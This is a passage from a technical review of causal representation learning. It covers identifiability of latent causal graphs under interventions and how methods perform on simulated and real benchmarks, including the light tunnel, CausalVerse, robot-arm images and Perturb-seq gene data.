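| Second light | {1, 2, 4} and {3} |

Sensors with a common hidden parent stay dependent in every dataset, because the interventions never cut an arrow from a hidden variable to a sensor. So the analyst looks for the largest sets of sensors that share a group in every dataset. These are {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3}, so there are three hidden variables, called A, B and C.

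The next step is to find the arrows between the hidden variables. Two of these variables are dependent in a dataset exactly when one group contains all the sensors of both. A and B become independent in the third dataset, and C becomes independent of both A and B in the fourth. Under the assumptions, a pair with no arrow would be independent in at least two datasets. Each of the three pairs is independent in only one, so each has an arrow.

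A perfect intervention on one variable removes only the arrows into that variable. The fourth dataset separates C from both A and B, so C is its target, and the arrows are A → C and B → C. But the third dataset could come from either an intervention on B that cuts A → B or an intervention on A that cuts B → A.

Jiang and Aragam call A → B an isolated edge if A has no parents and B has no parent other than A. They prove that independence tests cannot determine the direction of such an edge when the targets are unknown. Their main theorem states that the graph is identified up to isolated edges, but this can leave the directions of other edges undetermined too. For example, without the direct arrow from the arm to the second light, the graph is the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, and only its first arrow is isolated. Reversing that arrow gives the fork Z₁ ← Z₂ → Z₃, in which both arrows are isolated. The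 chain, the fork and the reversed chain all produce the same list of groups, so the method cannot determine the direction of either arrow.

With extra assumptions, the data can still determine the missing directions. If an intervention always changes its target's distribution and the sensors register the change, then in the third dataset sensor 2's distribution changes and sensor 1's does not. The target must therefore be B, which gives A → B. Jiang and Aragam mention such assumptions but do not use them.

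### Imaginary subsets

Recovering the sensor groups can also fail if there is an imaginary subset, which is a maximal set of observed variables that stay together in every dataset even though no single hidden variable affects them all. The theorem requires that no such subset exists.

One of the paper's examples has six sensors and the groups {1, 4, 5}, {2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 6} and {4, 5, 6} in every dataset. Three independent hidden variables can produce this pattern if each affects a different one of the first three groups. Every pair of sensors among 4, 5 and 6 then shares a parent and is dependent, so {4, 5, 6} appears as a group even though no variable affects all three. Adding a fourth independent variable that affects {4, 5, 6} would not change the pattern, so the method cannot determine whether there are three hidden variables or four.

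An analyst can rule out imaginary subsets by assuming that only one hidden variable has no hidden parents. Another option is to check whether other sets already explain all the dependences within a given set. Every imaginary subset has this property, so if no set has it, there are no imaginary subsets. Some genuine sets also have it, so having it doesn't prove that a set is imaginary.

A third option allows imaginary subsets but assumes that every hidden variable has a "pure child", an observed variable that no other hidden variable affects. The analyst then chooses the smallest collection of sets that explains all the dependences. In the six-sensor example, this gives three hidden variables.

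Recovering the number of hidden variables also depends on intervening on all of them. Suppose the true graph is the chain with one sensor per variable, and nobody intervenes on the second light. A model with only two hidden variables, in which sensor 3 is a noisy reading of the first light, then fits the data just as well.

In simulations with pure children, the average SHD rose from 0.01 with two hidden and five observed variables to 2.35 with four and eight.

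### How a measurement model differs from an invertible mixing function

A measurement model allows noisy sensors and doesn't require the observations to determine the latent values, but different sensors must respond to different latent variables. If every pixel of an image responds to every latent variable, all the pixels are dependent in every dataset, and the method finds only one latent variable. The theorems for invertible mixing allow such images but don't allow noise. One noiseless sensor for each latent variable would satisfy both sets of assumptions.

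Measurement models can sometimes identify the hidden values too. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a nonlinear result that uses pure children to recover hidden variables up to a separate invertible rescaling of each, if the measurements preserve enough information. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also assumes that each observed variable depends on only a few hidden ones, but its hidden variables are discrete.

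### Hidden causes shared by latent variables

Li, Pan and Bareinboim's *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (2024) again allows a general invertible mixing function, and it lets latent variables share hidden causes. But it assumes that the analyst knows the intervention targets and the latent graph, including which variables share a hidden cause. It also assumes that the hidden causes affect the observations only through the latent variables. In the paper's medical example, socioeconomic status influences both sleep and drug treatment but does not directly affect a recording of brain activity.

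Li and colleagues show that undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per variable no longer guarantee recovery if two variables share a hidden cause, even when the graph is known. The numbers in their printed counterexample don't quite match, but a small correction repairs it. Let Z₁ = U and Z₂ = U + W, where U and W are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1 and 3. One intervention draws Z₁ from N(0, 2), and the other draws Z₂ from N(0, 2). A rival model uses

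Ẑ₁ = Z₁ − Z₂
Ẑ₂ = 2Z₁ + Z₂

| Dataset | Variance of Ẑ₁ | Variance of Ẑ₂ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 3 | 12 | −3 |
| Intervention on Z₁ | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Intervention on Z₂ | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Each intervention changes the variance of one rival variable, leaves the other's variance unchanged, and removes the correlation between them. Perfect interventions on two variables with a shared hidden cause should have these same effects, so the rival variables fit all three datasets even though they mix Z₁ and Z₂.

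The example depends on the coincidence that the product of the two new variances, 2 × 2, equals the product of the undisturbed ones, 1 × 4. If the products differed, no competing linear model could have uncorrelated variables in both interventional datasets. The counterexample therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every choice of interventions, but a genericity condition might still restore identification.

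A second perfect intervention on the same variable removes the problem. A perfect intervention cuts the influence of both parents and hidden causes, so the ratio of the two densities still depends on Zᵢ alone. If the two interventions meet the strict discrepancy condition, the ratio gives Zᵢ up to rescaling, as in the theorem for coupled pairs. This calculation doesn't use n or the latent graph and only requires that the image determine Zᵢ.

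However, an analyst who has only such pairs can overlook the hidden cause. In the example, Z₁ and Z₂ are independent in every dataset that intervenes on either of them, so a model with no arrows and no hidden cause fits all of these datasets. That model predicts a correlation of 0 in data without interventions, where the true correlation is 0.5.

Interventions on other variables can help as well. Take the chain of the arm and two lights, and suppose that the arm and the first light share a hidden cause. The analyst has undisturbed data, two different soft interventions on the second light and one perfect intervention on the first. The argument has three steps:

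1. Comparing each soft intervention with the undisturbed data leaves only the second light's mechanism, which involves Z₂ and Z₃. If the two changes are sufficiently different, Ẑ₂ and Ẑ₃ cannot depend on the arm.
2. The perfect intervention makes the arm independent of both lights. By the quantile argument from the proof for known targets, Ẑ₁ depends on the arm alone.
3. Comparing the perfect intervention with the undisturbed data leaves a ratio that involves only Z₁ and Z₂. Since Ẑ₁ doesn't depend on the second light, Ẑ₂ can't either.

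So the analyst can recover the arm and the first light separately, even though they share a hidden cause and nobody intervened on the arm. The second light may remain mixed with the first.

The difference between two datasets generally depends only on the variables whose mechanisms changed, any variables linked to them by hidden causes, and the parents of all of these. Given enough sufficiently different comparisons, the estimates of these variables don't depend on any others. For example, suppose Z₁ causes Z₂, Z₃ causes Z₄, and a hidden cause affects both Z₂ and Z₃. Undisturbed data and one soft intervention on each of Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are enough to separate these three variables from Z₄, but not necessarily from one another.

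Li and colleagues turn these rules into an algorithm that uses the graph and the list of interventions to find which variables the data can separate. Every separation it finds is correct, but it may miss some. They also simulated the four-variable graph with only two perfect interventions on Z₃. As the theory predicts, the estimate of Z₃ correlated more strongly with the true Z₃ than with the other variables. The separation was less clear, though, than in two of their three simulations without hidden causes.

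## Can the models be recovered from finite simulated data?

Identifiability theorems assume that the exact distribution of X in each environment is known. In practice, an analyst has only a finite sample from each environment, and must choose a family of functions for the encoder, estimate densities or scores, and search for the best fit, usually by training a neural network. The sample may be too small, the family may not contain the inverse of g, or training may stop at a poor fit. A model that recovers the wrong variables for one of these reasons does not contradict the theorems, because they cover only models that fit the distribution in every environment exactly.

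When interventions are weak, a model that is identifiable in theory can take a very large number of samples to recover. Suppose the two interventions on the arm draw its position from N(0, 1) and N(0.01, 1). The theorem for coupled pairs applies, because the log-ratio of the densities always increases with position. But even someone who could read the position directly would need about 80,000 samples from each dataset before the difference in means reached two standard errors. With a shift of 1, eight samples from each would be enough.

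In a simulation, researchers know the true variables and graph, so they can check what training finds.

### Likelihood with normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network whose Jacobian determinant is cheap to compute. If the encoder h is a flow, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact log-likelihood of an observation x in environment k:

log pₖ(x) = log qₖ(h(x)) + log |det J(x)|

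Here qₖ is the candidate's latent density and J is the Jacobian of h. von Kügelgen and colleagues build a candidate graph and candidate intervention targets into qₖ. All environments share the encoder and every mechanism that no intervention has replaced. Training maximises the total log-likelihood.

Their main experiment, from 2023, has two latent variables, Z₁ = U₁ and Z₂ = αZ₁ + U₂, with standard normal noise and |α| between 2 and 10. A random three-layer network turns these into two observed coordinates. There is one dataset without interventions and one for a perfect intervention on each variable, which draws that variable from a normal distribution with mean 2 or −2. Each dataset has 200,000 points.

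The researchers generated 50 such models and fitted four candidates to each, with or without an arrow and with the intervention targets correct or swapped. The two candidates without an arrow differ only in the names of the variables, so the four candidates represent three hypotheses: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. The researchers trained each candidate from three random starting points and kept the version with the highest validation likelihood.

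In most of the 50 cases, the correct candidate had the highest likelihood on held-out data. A high MCC alone would be weak evidence, because the two variables have a correlation of at least 0.89 in undisturbed data, but only the correct candidate had MCC values close to 1. In the remaining cases, choosing by likelihood would have given the wrong graph or targets. With so many points in only two dimensions, these errors are more likely due to poor training than to a shortage of data.

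Both the true model and the candidates had linear Gaussian mechanisms, so only the mixing function was flexible. The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues already covers this case and doesn't need the genericity condition. The experiment therefore shows that training can usually find the right model, but doesn't test identification with nonparametric mechanisms.

A follow-up with three variables comes closer to such a test. The graph is the fork Z₂ ← Z₁ → Z₃, and random neural networks set the mean and spread of each variable given its parents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues provided one intervention per variable, although their theorem for three or more variables uses two. They fixed the causal order, used a second flow to learn the mechanisms, and compared assignments of the intervention targets. Two assignments count as correct because swapping Z₂ and Z₃ preserves the causal order.

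In most of the 20 generated models, one of these two assignments had the highest likelihood, and its variables approximately matched the true ones. The margins over the wrong assignments were smaller than in the first experiment. The method also doesn't return a graph, because the second flow can use more or fewer arrows than the true graph has. The researchers leave extracting the arrows to future work.

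Fitting every candidate quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. If we name each variable after the dataset that targets it, there is one candidate for each possible graph: 3 for two variables, 25 for three and 29,281 for five. Comparing only causal orders reduces the count for five variables to 120, but each order still needs its own training runs.

### The cost of estimating scores

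When the pairs of datasets are known, GSCALE-I chooses an encoder by comparing score functions, so it doesn't have to search over graphs. Varıcı and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 100 random graphs per setting, with five or eight latent variables and each possible arrow present with probability 1/2. Each variable is the square root of a quadratic function of its parents, plus normal noise. The observations, X = tanh(GZ), have between 5 and 100 coordinates.

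These simulations make the algorithm's task considerably easier. The encoder has the form H · arctanh(X), so its nonlinear part is already correct and training only has to find the matrix H. The graph-building step considers only arrows from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, so it could produce the nearly perfect graphs reported below only if the numbering followed the causal order.

The researchers ran the algorithm once with exact scores, calculated from the true model, and once with scores estimated by sliced score matching, which trains a neural network to approximate the gradient of the log density. The table also includes their algorithm for linear mixing, which needs only one perfect intervention per variable. In its first row, the estimated scores come directly from covariance matrices. Ranges cover different numbers of observed coordinates, and the last column gives the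 average SHD of a graph with no arrows.

| Mixing and mechanisms | Variables | MCC, exact scores | MCC, estimated scores | SHD, exact scores | SHD, estimated scores | SHD, empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, linear | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.08–0.23 | 5 |
| Linear, quadratic | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16–0.24 | 4.45–4.88 | 5 |
| Tanh, quadratic | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.02–0.06 | 5.00–5.45 | 5 |
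| Tanh, quadratic | 8 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.64–0.71 | 1.40–1.82 | 10.2–12.9 | 14 |

The algorithms recover almost everything when they are given exact scores. With estimated scores and tanh mixing, the five-variable graphs they recover are no better than a graph with no arrows, and the eight-variable graphs are only a little better.

The second row shows that an estimator can recover the variables almost perfectly and still get the graph wrong. The linear rows use 50,000 samples per environment. In the second row's setting, going from 5,000 to 50,000 samples only reduced the SHD from 6.0–6.4 to 4.5–4.9, so collecting more data of the same kind would improve the graph slowly.

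In their conference paper, Varıcı and colleagues call access to accurate score differences the "practical bottleneck" of their approach. Part of the difficulty is that subtracting two similar scores magnifies estimation errors. For a variable with noise variance 1, the two interventions in the tanh simulations draw from N(0, 2) and N(0, 3). The scores are −z/2 and −z/3, which differ by only z/6. If the estimate of the first score is 10% too large, the difference is 30% too large.

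The recovered graph is especially sensitive to such errors. In a separate test with linear mixing, Varıcı and colleagues added random noise to exact scores. Noise only about 6% as large as the score (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels) produced graph errors as large as those from estimated scores.

### From coordinates to images

Estimating the log-ratio with a classifier avoids subtracting two separately estimated scores. Varıcı and colleagues used this approach on simulated 64-by-64-pixel images of three coloured balls. The six latent variables are the balls' horizontal and vertical positions. They follow a linear Gaussian model, except that the simulation discards any sample in which a ball would leave the image. The five datasets each had their own random graph and 10,000 images per environment.

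One autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduced each image to 64 numbers. A second autoencoder reduced these to six while also minimising the score differences that GSCALE-I uses. The printed distributions for the two interventions on each variable are identical, which would make the pairs useless, so one of the variances is probably a misprint.

The five MCC values were 0.98, 0.49, 0.65, 0.87 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.76. The low values came from runs in which one of the autoencoders had not learned to reconstruct its input. An analyst can measure reconstruction error without knowing the true variables, and so could use it to discard failed runs, though five datasets are little evidence that this is reliable.

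Buchholz and colleagues had earlier reported MCCs of 0.87 with two balls and 0.94 with five, using a method that assumes a linear Gaussian latent model. They trained repeatedly on a single image dataset for each number of balls. Since Varıcı and colleagues found large differences between datasets, the two sets of results are hard to compare.

### When several mechanisms change

Ng and colleagues (2025) tested their method for environments in which any number of mechanisms can change. They used a variational autoencoder, which maximises a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the likelihood itself. Its latent distribution has additive normal noise and a learnable graph. To favour sparse solutions, they penalised the number of edges in the Markov network.

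The researchers simulated three latent variables in a chain and in a collider. Random two-layer networks linked the variables, and the means and variances of the noise changed between environments. The method found the correct graph in both cases. Scatter plots show a clear one-to-one relation between the estimated and true values of the first two variables and a looser one for the third, which the theorem allows to remain mixed with its surrounding parents. They don't report an MCC or SHD for these simulations, or how many environments and samples they used. The number of environments matters because the paper's formula requires at least 14 for the chain.

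The simulated mechanisms also don't meet the theorem's conditions. The networks use leaky ReLU activations, so each function is piecewise linear. Within each piece, the log density is quadratic and all its third derivatives are zero, but the theorem requires these derivatives to vary between environments at every latent state. The method's success therefore doesn't confirm the argument from third derivatives. It may depend on information at the boundaries between pieces, or on the preference for sparse graphs.

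Further tests suggest that how well a model fits the data can help choose the number of latent variables and the strength of the sparsity penalty when the true model is unknown. Models with only one or two latent variables reconstructed the data poorly. A strong sparsity penalty also worsened the fit, while a weaker one gave fewer edges than no penalty without worsening the fit.

For linear mixing, Jin and Syrgkanis's method of matching noise terms across datasets can fail if the noise distributions differ between datasets. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2026) introduces CREATOR, an algorithm that allows them to differ. It searches for a linear combination of the observations that, in every dataset, is independent of the residuals from regressing the observations on it.

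In the running example, the arm's position passes this test because regressing the light's brightness on it leaves only U₂. The brightness fails unless both noise terms are normal, because regressing the arm's position on the brightness leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the brightness but still depends on it. CREATOR removes the variable it has found and repeats the search, then prunes unnecessary arrows. The paper reports better results than competing methods on simulated data, although the recovered variables can still be mixed with their surrounding parents.

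### How many samples are enough?

Lee and colleagues (March 2026) prove finite-sample guarantees for their method with linear mixing, a linear latent model and interventions that hold several variables constant. Let N be the total number of samples, D the number of observed coordinates, and r the largest number of variables that still vary under any intervention. Under their conditions, all of the following hold with probability at least 1 − 1/(DN):

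- The method identifies every intervention target, up to relabelling.
- The typical error in a column of the mixing matrix G, up to scale, is at most of order √(r · log(DN)/N).
- The method recovers the exact graph if every nonzero causal coefficient is larger than a threshold of order n · √(log(DN)/N).

If we ignore the logarithm, quadrupling the number of samples halves the error. Doubling the number of latent variables requires about four times as many samples to detect arrows of the same strength. The number of observed coordinates has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm.

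The guarantees contain unspecified constants, so they don't give an actual sample size. The full threshold for the graph also includes the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the observed covariance matrices. If that ratio rises from 1 to 10, the threshold becomes 1,000 times larger, and offsetting the increase takes about a million times as many samples. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may need far fewer samples.

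For the mixing matrix, the bound is much too loose. In the earlier example with ten lights, each dataset spans a six-dimensional space. Because the model has no sensor noise and Lee and colleagues hold the targets at zero, six observations are normally enough to determine that space without error. The targets and the columns of G can then be recovered exactly, and sampling error affects only the graph, which depends on estimated variances.

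The only other error bounds that Lee and colleagues knew of come from a 2024 paper by Emre Acartürk and colleagues. It also assumes linear mixing without sensor noise, but allows nonparametric mechanisms and soft interventions on single variables. Its error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues assume a linear latent model and interventions that hold their targets constant.

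Neither result covers nonparametric mixing. A bound for that case would have to show that a model is nearly correct whenever it nearly fits the data, and the identifiability proofs do not establish this. They differentiate an equation between log-ratios, and a tiny error in a function can produce a large error in its derivative. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000z) to a log-ratio changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. A finite-sample guarantee would therefore need limits on how sharply the densities and the mixing function can bend. The nonparametric theorems do not impose such limits.

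## What happens on realistic simulations and real data?

The simulations in the previous section mostly matched the assumptions of the methods they tested. With real data, researchers can rarely check a method's results against the true values of the latent variables, because nobody knows them. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* by testing methods on a machine whose hidden causes they could set themselves.

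### A light tunnel with known inputs

The machine is a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The latent variables are five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarisers. The outputs are photographs and readings from sensors that measure light intensity, electrical current and the polarisers' angles.

The physics is simple. Pixel brightness is roughly linear in the LED settings until the camera overexposes. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

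cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ allows for the light that leaks through even when the polarisers are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the two angles, but reflections from the polarisers' frames form a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately. Different inputs therefore give different images. A network trained with the true inputs as labels can reliably read all five from new photographs.

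For their interventional test, Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from a linear model with normal noise. They took 10,000 photographs without intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each input, which makes six environments and 60,000 images. They ran the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which assumes this kind of latent model, on these images. For comparison, they ran it on images from a deterministic simulator, a small neural network trained to reproduce the tunnel's photographs from the same inputs. The table gives averages over five training runs.

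| Images | MCC | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

The researchers gave each estimated graph as many arrows as the true one, so every wrong arrow adds two to the SHD. The method therefore got one arrow wrong on the simulated images and an average of nearly four wrong on the real ones. The five runs on the real images also produced very different graphs.

It is unclear whether the interventions cut each target off from its parents. The paper describes each intervention as a shift in the target's mean. If the target otherwise responded to its parents as before, these were pure noise interventions, which Buchholz and colleagues showed cannot determine the graph even with ideal data. But *CIDER-FM* (2026), which reuses the dataset, describes the interventions as randomised assignments, which would make them perfect.

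The photographs are real, but a computer program sets the causal relations among the inputs. Gamella and colleagues point out that their data can therefore test assumptions about the mixing function but not about the latent causal model. The interventional method they chose also relies on a linear Gaussian latent model, so the experiment doesn't test the main claim of the nonparametric theorems, that identification is possible without such a model. However, those theorems also assume that the image is an exact function of the latent variables, which isn't true in the tunnel.

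### What noise does to the density ratio

Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to noise, which they consider the main difference between the two sets of images. The LEDs control their brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complex ways, and the camera adds noise of its own. They suggest that noise may leave the method without the statistical power it needs to detect the effects of interventions in the latent space.

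Noise also causes an error that more data cannot remove. Return to the arm and the light, with Z₁ standard normal and Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂, and suppose an intervention draws the arm's position from N(1, 1). Without measurement noise, the log-ratio of the two densities is z₁ − 1/2, which isolates the arm. Now suppose one sensor reads the light exactly (Y₂ = Z₂), while the arm's sensor adds normal noise with variance s² to give a reading Y₁. Many arm positions could have produced the same pair of readings, and averaging over them gives the log-ratio

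(y₁ + 2s² · y₂)/(1 + 5s²) + constant

The light now appears in the ratio because its brightness helps infer where the arm really is. If s² = 1, the light's reading has twice the weight of the arm's. The ratio is exact, so a classifier trained on unlimited data would learn the same mixture.

If s² = 0.01, however, the light has only 2% of the arm's weight. The tunnel's noise is probably fairly weak in this sense, since a supervised network can read the inputs from the photographs. This error alone seems unlikely to explain a fall in MCC from 0.89 to 0.29. A loss of statistical power, or a training problem that noise makes worse, is a more plausible cause. The simulator may also differ from the tunnel in ways other than noise. A cleaner experiment would add noise to the simulated images in small steps to find where the method starts to fail.

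Allowing for noise in the theory only partly solves the problem. The results of Buchholz and colleagues can in principle be extended to additive noise, although their implementation assumes no noise. But the tunnel's noise is not additive, because the polarisers dim the flicker along with the light.

### Failures that noise does not explain

Gamella and colleagues tested two other kinds of method, and for these the simulated images were hardly easier than the real ones.

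The first was the method from *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, which tries to recover the latent variables that several simultaneous measurements share. It pools all the environments and doesn't use the interventions as a signal. It recovered the LED colours from the photographs combined with the current and light sensor readings. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the photographs combined with the angle sensor readings, even though those sensors measure the angles almost perfectly. The part of the model that processed the sensor readings learned to copy them, but the part that processed the photographs didn't learn to find the angles, although a supervised network with the same architecture could.

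The other method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images in which interventions occur over time, and it requires the intervention target at each step. The researchers recorded 100,000 steps and scored how well each group of estimated variables predicted the input it was meant to represent. The average R² was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. The highest R² for predicting an input from the wrong group was above 0.6 in both cases, so the model captured some information about the inputs but did not separate them correctly.

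Gamella and colleagues could not determine why these two methods failed. They searched over many training settings, reproduced experiments from the original papers to check their software, and asked the methods' developers for help, but they could not rule out an unsuitable network architecture or too little data. They describe this as a reproducibility problem. Many methods had no public, well-documented code, which limited what they could test, and small implementation decisions had drastic effects. For example, the contrastive method failed in early trials when the noise terms in the latent model had a nonzero mean.

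The researchers consider only failure on their benchmark informative, because a method that succeeds in such a simple system could still fail in a more complicated one. But failure is also hard to interpret when the same method fails on noise-free simulated images. Of the three results, only the contrastive method's points to a particular property of real measurements.

After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, Gamella and colleagues corrected a statement about the R² metric and clarified why different inputs give different images. Yao and colleagues, from Locatello's group, cite the light-tunnel paper when discussing how easily R² can mislead, and they introduce another score, called T-MEX. For each estimated variable, T-MEX tests whether the estimate still depends on each true variable when the other true variables are held fixed. The score counts the results that differ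 from what the identifiability theorem predicts, so lower is better.

In a simulation with three latent variables, a well-trained estimate of Z₁ had an average T-MEX of 0.12. When the researchers mixed the other two variables into the estimate, T-MEX rose to 2.00, while the R² for Z₁ fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. Computing T-MEX requires the true values of the latent variables, which the light tunnel provides. Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to real videos of ants, but the models there learned to recognise a single behaviour from labelled frames, which is much easier than discovering several latent variables from interventions.

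As of December 2026, there appear to be no later reports of a method recovering all five inputs from the real photographs. *CIDER-FM* instead uses the data to predict a light sensor's reading from the LED settings when the polariser angles are hidden.

### Complex scenes without sensor noise

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has far more complicated scenes than the light tunnel, but they are all simulated. The benchmark contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes, which include people in rooms, colliding objects, robots and traffic. The scenes have between 3 and more than 100 latent variables, all with known values. The images don't include natural sensor noise, the main difficulty in the tunnel, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether a method can handle it.

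The researchers first tested four methods on three simple physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refraction. None of the methods learns from separate datasets collected under interventions on the latent variables. Sufficient Change comes closest because it uses labels for groups of images with different distributions. The table gives averages over the three scenes.

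| Method | Source of information | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | True latent values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | Differences between groups of images | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | Comparisons between images | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | Several views of the same scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | Preference for few dependencies | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods have a high R² but a much lower MCC, so their outputs contain most of the information about the latent variables without giving each variable its own coordinate. For two of them, Multiview and Contrastive Learning, this matches the theory, which only guarantees recovery of groups of variables.

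Sufficient Change does aim to recover variables separately, but it needs at least 2n + 1 groups of images to separate n changing variables. The test had only four groups, enough for one variable. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough groups, the MCC clearly improved. Wrong group labels hurt the results more than having too few groups did.

Videos were harder. Chen and colleagues ran five methods designed for changes over time on two scenes, one with falling objects and one with a robot, and no method's MCC exceeded 0.26 on either. These methods use frame order or information such as time and group labels, and again none requires interventions on single variables.

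*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* reuses two of the scenes to test how much the training task matters. The researchers kept the causal part of each method fixed and changed only the task, such as reconstructing images, matching two altered versions of the same image (contrastive learning), or filling in hidden parts. In the scene with a ball on a slope, which has seven latent variables, the MCC was 0.48 with reconstruction, 0.62 with matching and 0.38 with filling in hidden parts. In the robot videos, which have 57 latent variables, the values were 0.25, 0.36 and 0.08, in the same order.

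Identifiability theorems usually don't cover this choice, because they apply only to models that fit the data exactly. In practice, the choice changed the MCC about as much as switching causal methods did in the original benchmark. A low score on CausalVerse can therefore result from a poor training task as well as from violated assumptions.

### A nonparametric method on simulated robot images

No interventional method that allows both a nonparametric latent model and a nonparametric mixing function appears to have been tested on real data yet. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest, using the score-based approach behind GSCALE-I to estimate six joint angles of a robot arm from simulated images with two camera views.

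Their first experiment satisfied the assumptions of the theorem for known pairs. For each joint, they generated two datasets with different perfect interventions. They then trained an encoder much as Varıcı and colleagues had for the images of coloured balls, compressing the images first and estimating the density ratios with classifiers.

Training used no joint angles. The researchers then used 1,000 labelled examples to fit a scale and a shift for each joint, which converted the estimates to angles. The root-mean-square error ranged from 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 degrees for the worst. A supervised system trained on about 6,500 labelled poses, 5% of the dataset, had errors of 7 to 22 degrees. With labels for the whole dataset, its errors fell to between 2 and 6 degrees.

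The experiment shows that the approach can recover several continuous variables from images when the interventions are ideal. The theorem guarantees recovery of each variable only up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear, rescaling, but a linear conversion was enough to get usable angles. The reported scores measure only the recovery of the joint angles, not of a causal graph.

The second experiment used videos of the arm moving between positions. Each environment favoured movement of one joint, but the others moved too. Consecutive frames were strongly correlated, and there was no separate dataset without interventions. Because the interventions were so imprecise, the researchers relied on a new theorem about recovering a group of variables, which they call the active block, instead of trying to separate individual joints.

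The active block contains every variable that some intervention targets. The theorem requires the block to include all its members' parents, so that the interventions change the score only in the block's coordinates. If the block has m variables, the score changes must span all m dimensions at almost every latent state. An encoder that confines these changes to m of its outputs then recovers the block up to an invertible transformation. If one of those outputs depended on a variable outside the block, the score would also change in that variable's coordinate. The theorem allows interventions that are soft, unpaired and aimed at several variables at once, but the variables within the block can remain completely mixed with one another.

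The videos also violate the conditions of this weaker theorem, so the experiment tests whether the theorem's training objective still helps. The researchers reserved six of the encoder's 32 outputs for the active block. Those six explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% when the network was trained only to reconstruct images. All 32 outputs explained 67%, and the compressed images explained 77%, so Acartürk and colleagues could trace part of the unexplained variance to the initial compression. These figures show that the information ended up in the right group of outputs, but they don't show that any output represents a particular joint.

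### Gene perturbations

With Perturb-seq, biologists can run thousands of interventions in one experiment. They alter the activity of chosen genes and then measure the expression of thousands of genes in each cell. Zhang, Squires and colleagues applied the discrepancy-VAE, their method for soft interventions, to a Perturb-seq dataset from 2019. It contains 8,907 unperturbed cells and 99,590 cells in which the experimenters had activated one or two of 105 genes.

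The researchers trained the model only on unperturbed cells and cells with one activated gene, then used it to predict the average expression of 5,000 genes for 112 pairs of activated genes. The average R² was 0.98 across all genes and 0.88 across the 20 that changed most. For some pairs, the model generated the wrong subpopulations of cells. To obtain a graph, they reduced the number of latent variables until the perturbations used all of them, which left seven, and chose the run with the fewest arrows.

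Later studies have kept prediction as the main test. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* compares the original method with a version built around known biological pathways. It uses the same data and a second collection of leukaemia cells with 158 double perturbations. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) introduces PerturbedVAE and compares it with four earlier models, including both versions of the discrepancy-VAE. It judges the models on double perturbations by how closely the average of their generated cells matches that of held-out real cells, and finds that PerturbedVAE performs best.

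Good predictions of this kind are useful, but they don't show that a model has found the true latent variables. One reason is that some genes are always highly active and others nearly silent, and these differences can dominate the R² across all genes. If a perturbation accounts for only 1% of the variation between genes, a model that predicts no effect still has an R² of 0.99. The R² for the most strongly affected genes is therefore more informative.

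Even perfect predictions on held-out combinations of interventions cannot show that a model has found the true variables. Under the assumptions of Zhang, Squires and colleagues, a model can predict unseen combinations correctly while its variables remain mixtures of the true ones. A simple model with no causal graph could also do well if the effects of two perturbations roughly add up, by summing the separate effects.

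A direct test would need independent measurements of the latent variables. The benchmark doesn't include any for gene programs, which are groups of genes that act together, and it isn't obvious what those measurements would be.

### Real latent variables with simulated measurements

Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, use the measured activities of 11 proteins in human immune cells as the true latent variables and simulate the observations from them. The protein measurements come from nine experimental conditions rather than from gene perturbations, and seven of these conditions stimulate or inhibit known proteins. In the light tunnel, by contrast, the measurements are real and the causal relations among the latent variables are artificial.

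The simulated observations are 100 linear combinations of the protein activities plus normal noise. The method receives the causal graph and the intervention targets, so the experiment tests how well it estimates the latent values, not whether it can discover the causal structure.

Its approach to noise is relevant to the problem in the tunnel. If a reading y equals a true value plus normal noise with variance σ², the best estimate of the true value is

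y + σ² · (slope of the log density of y)

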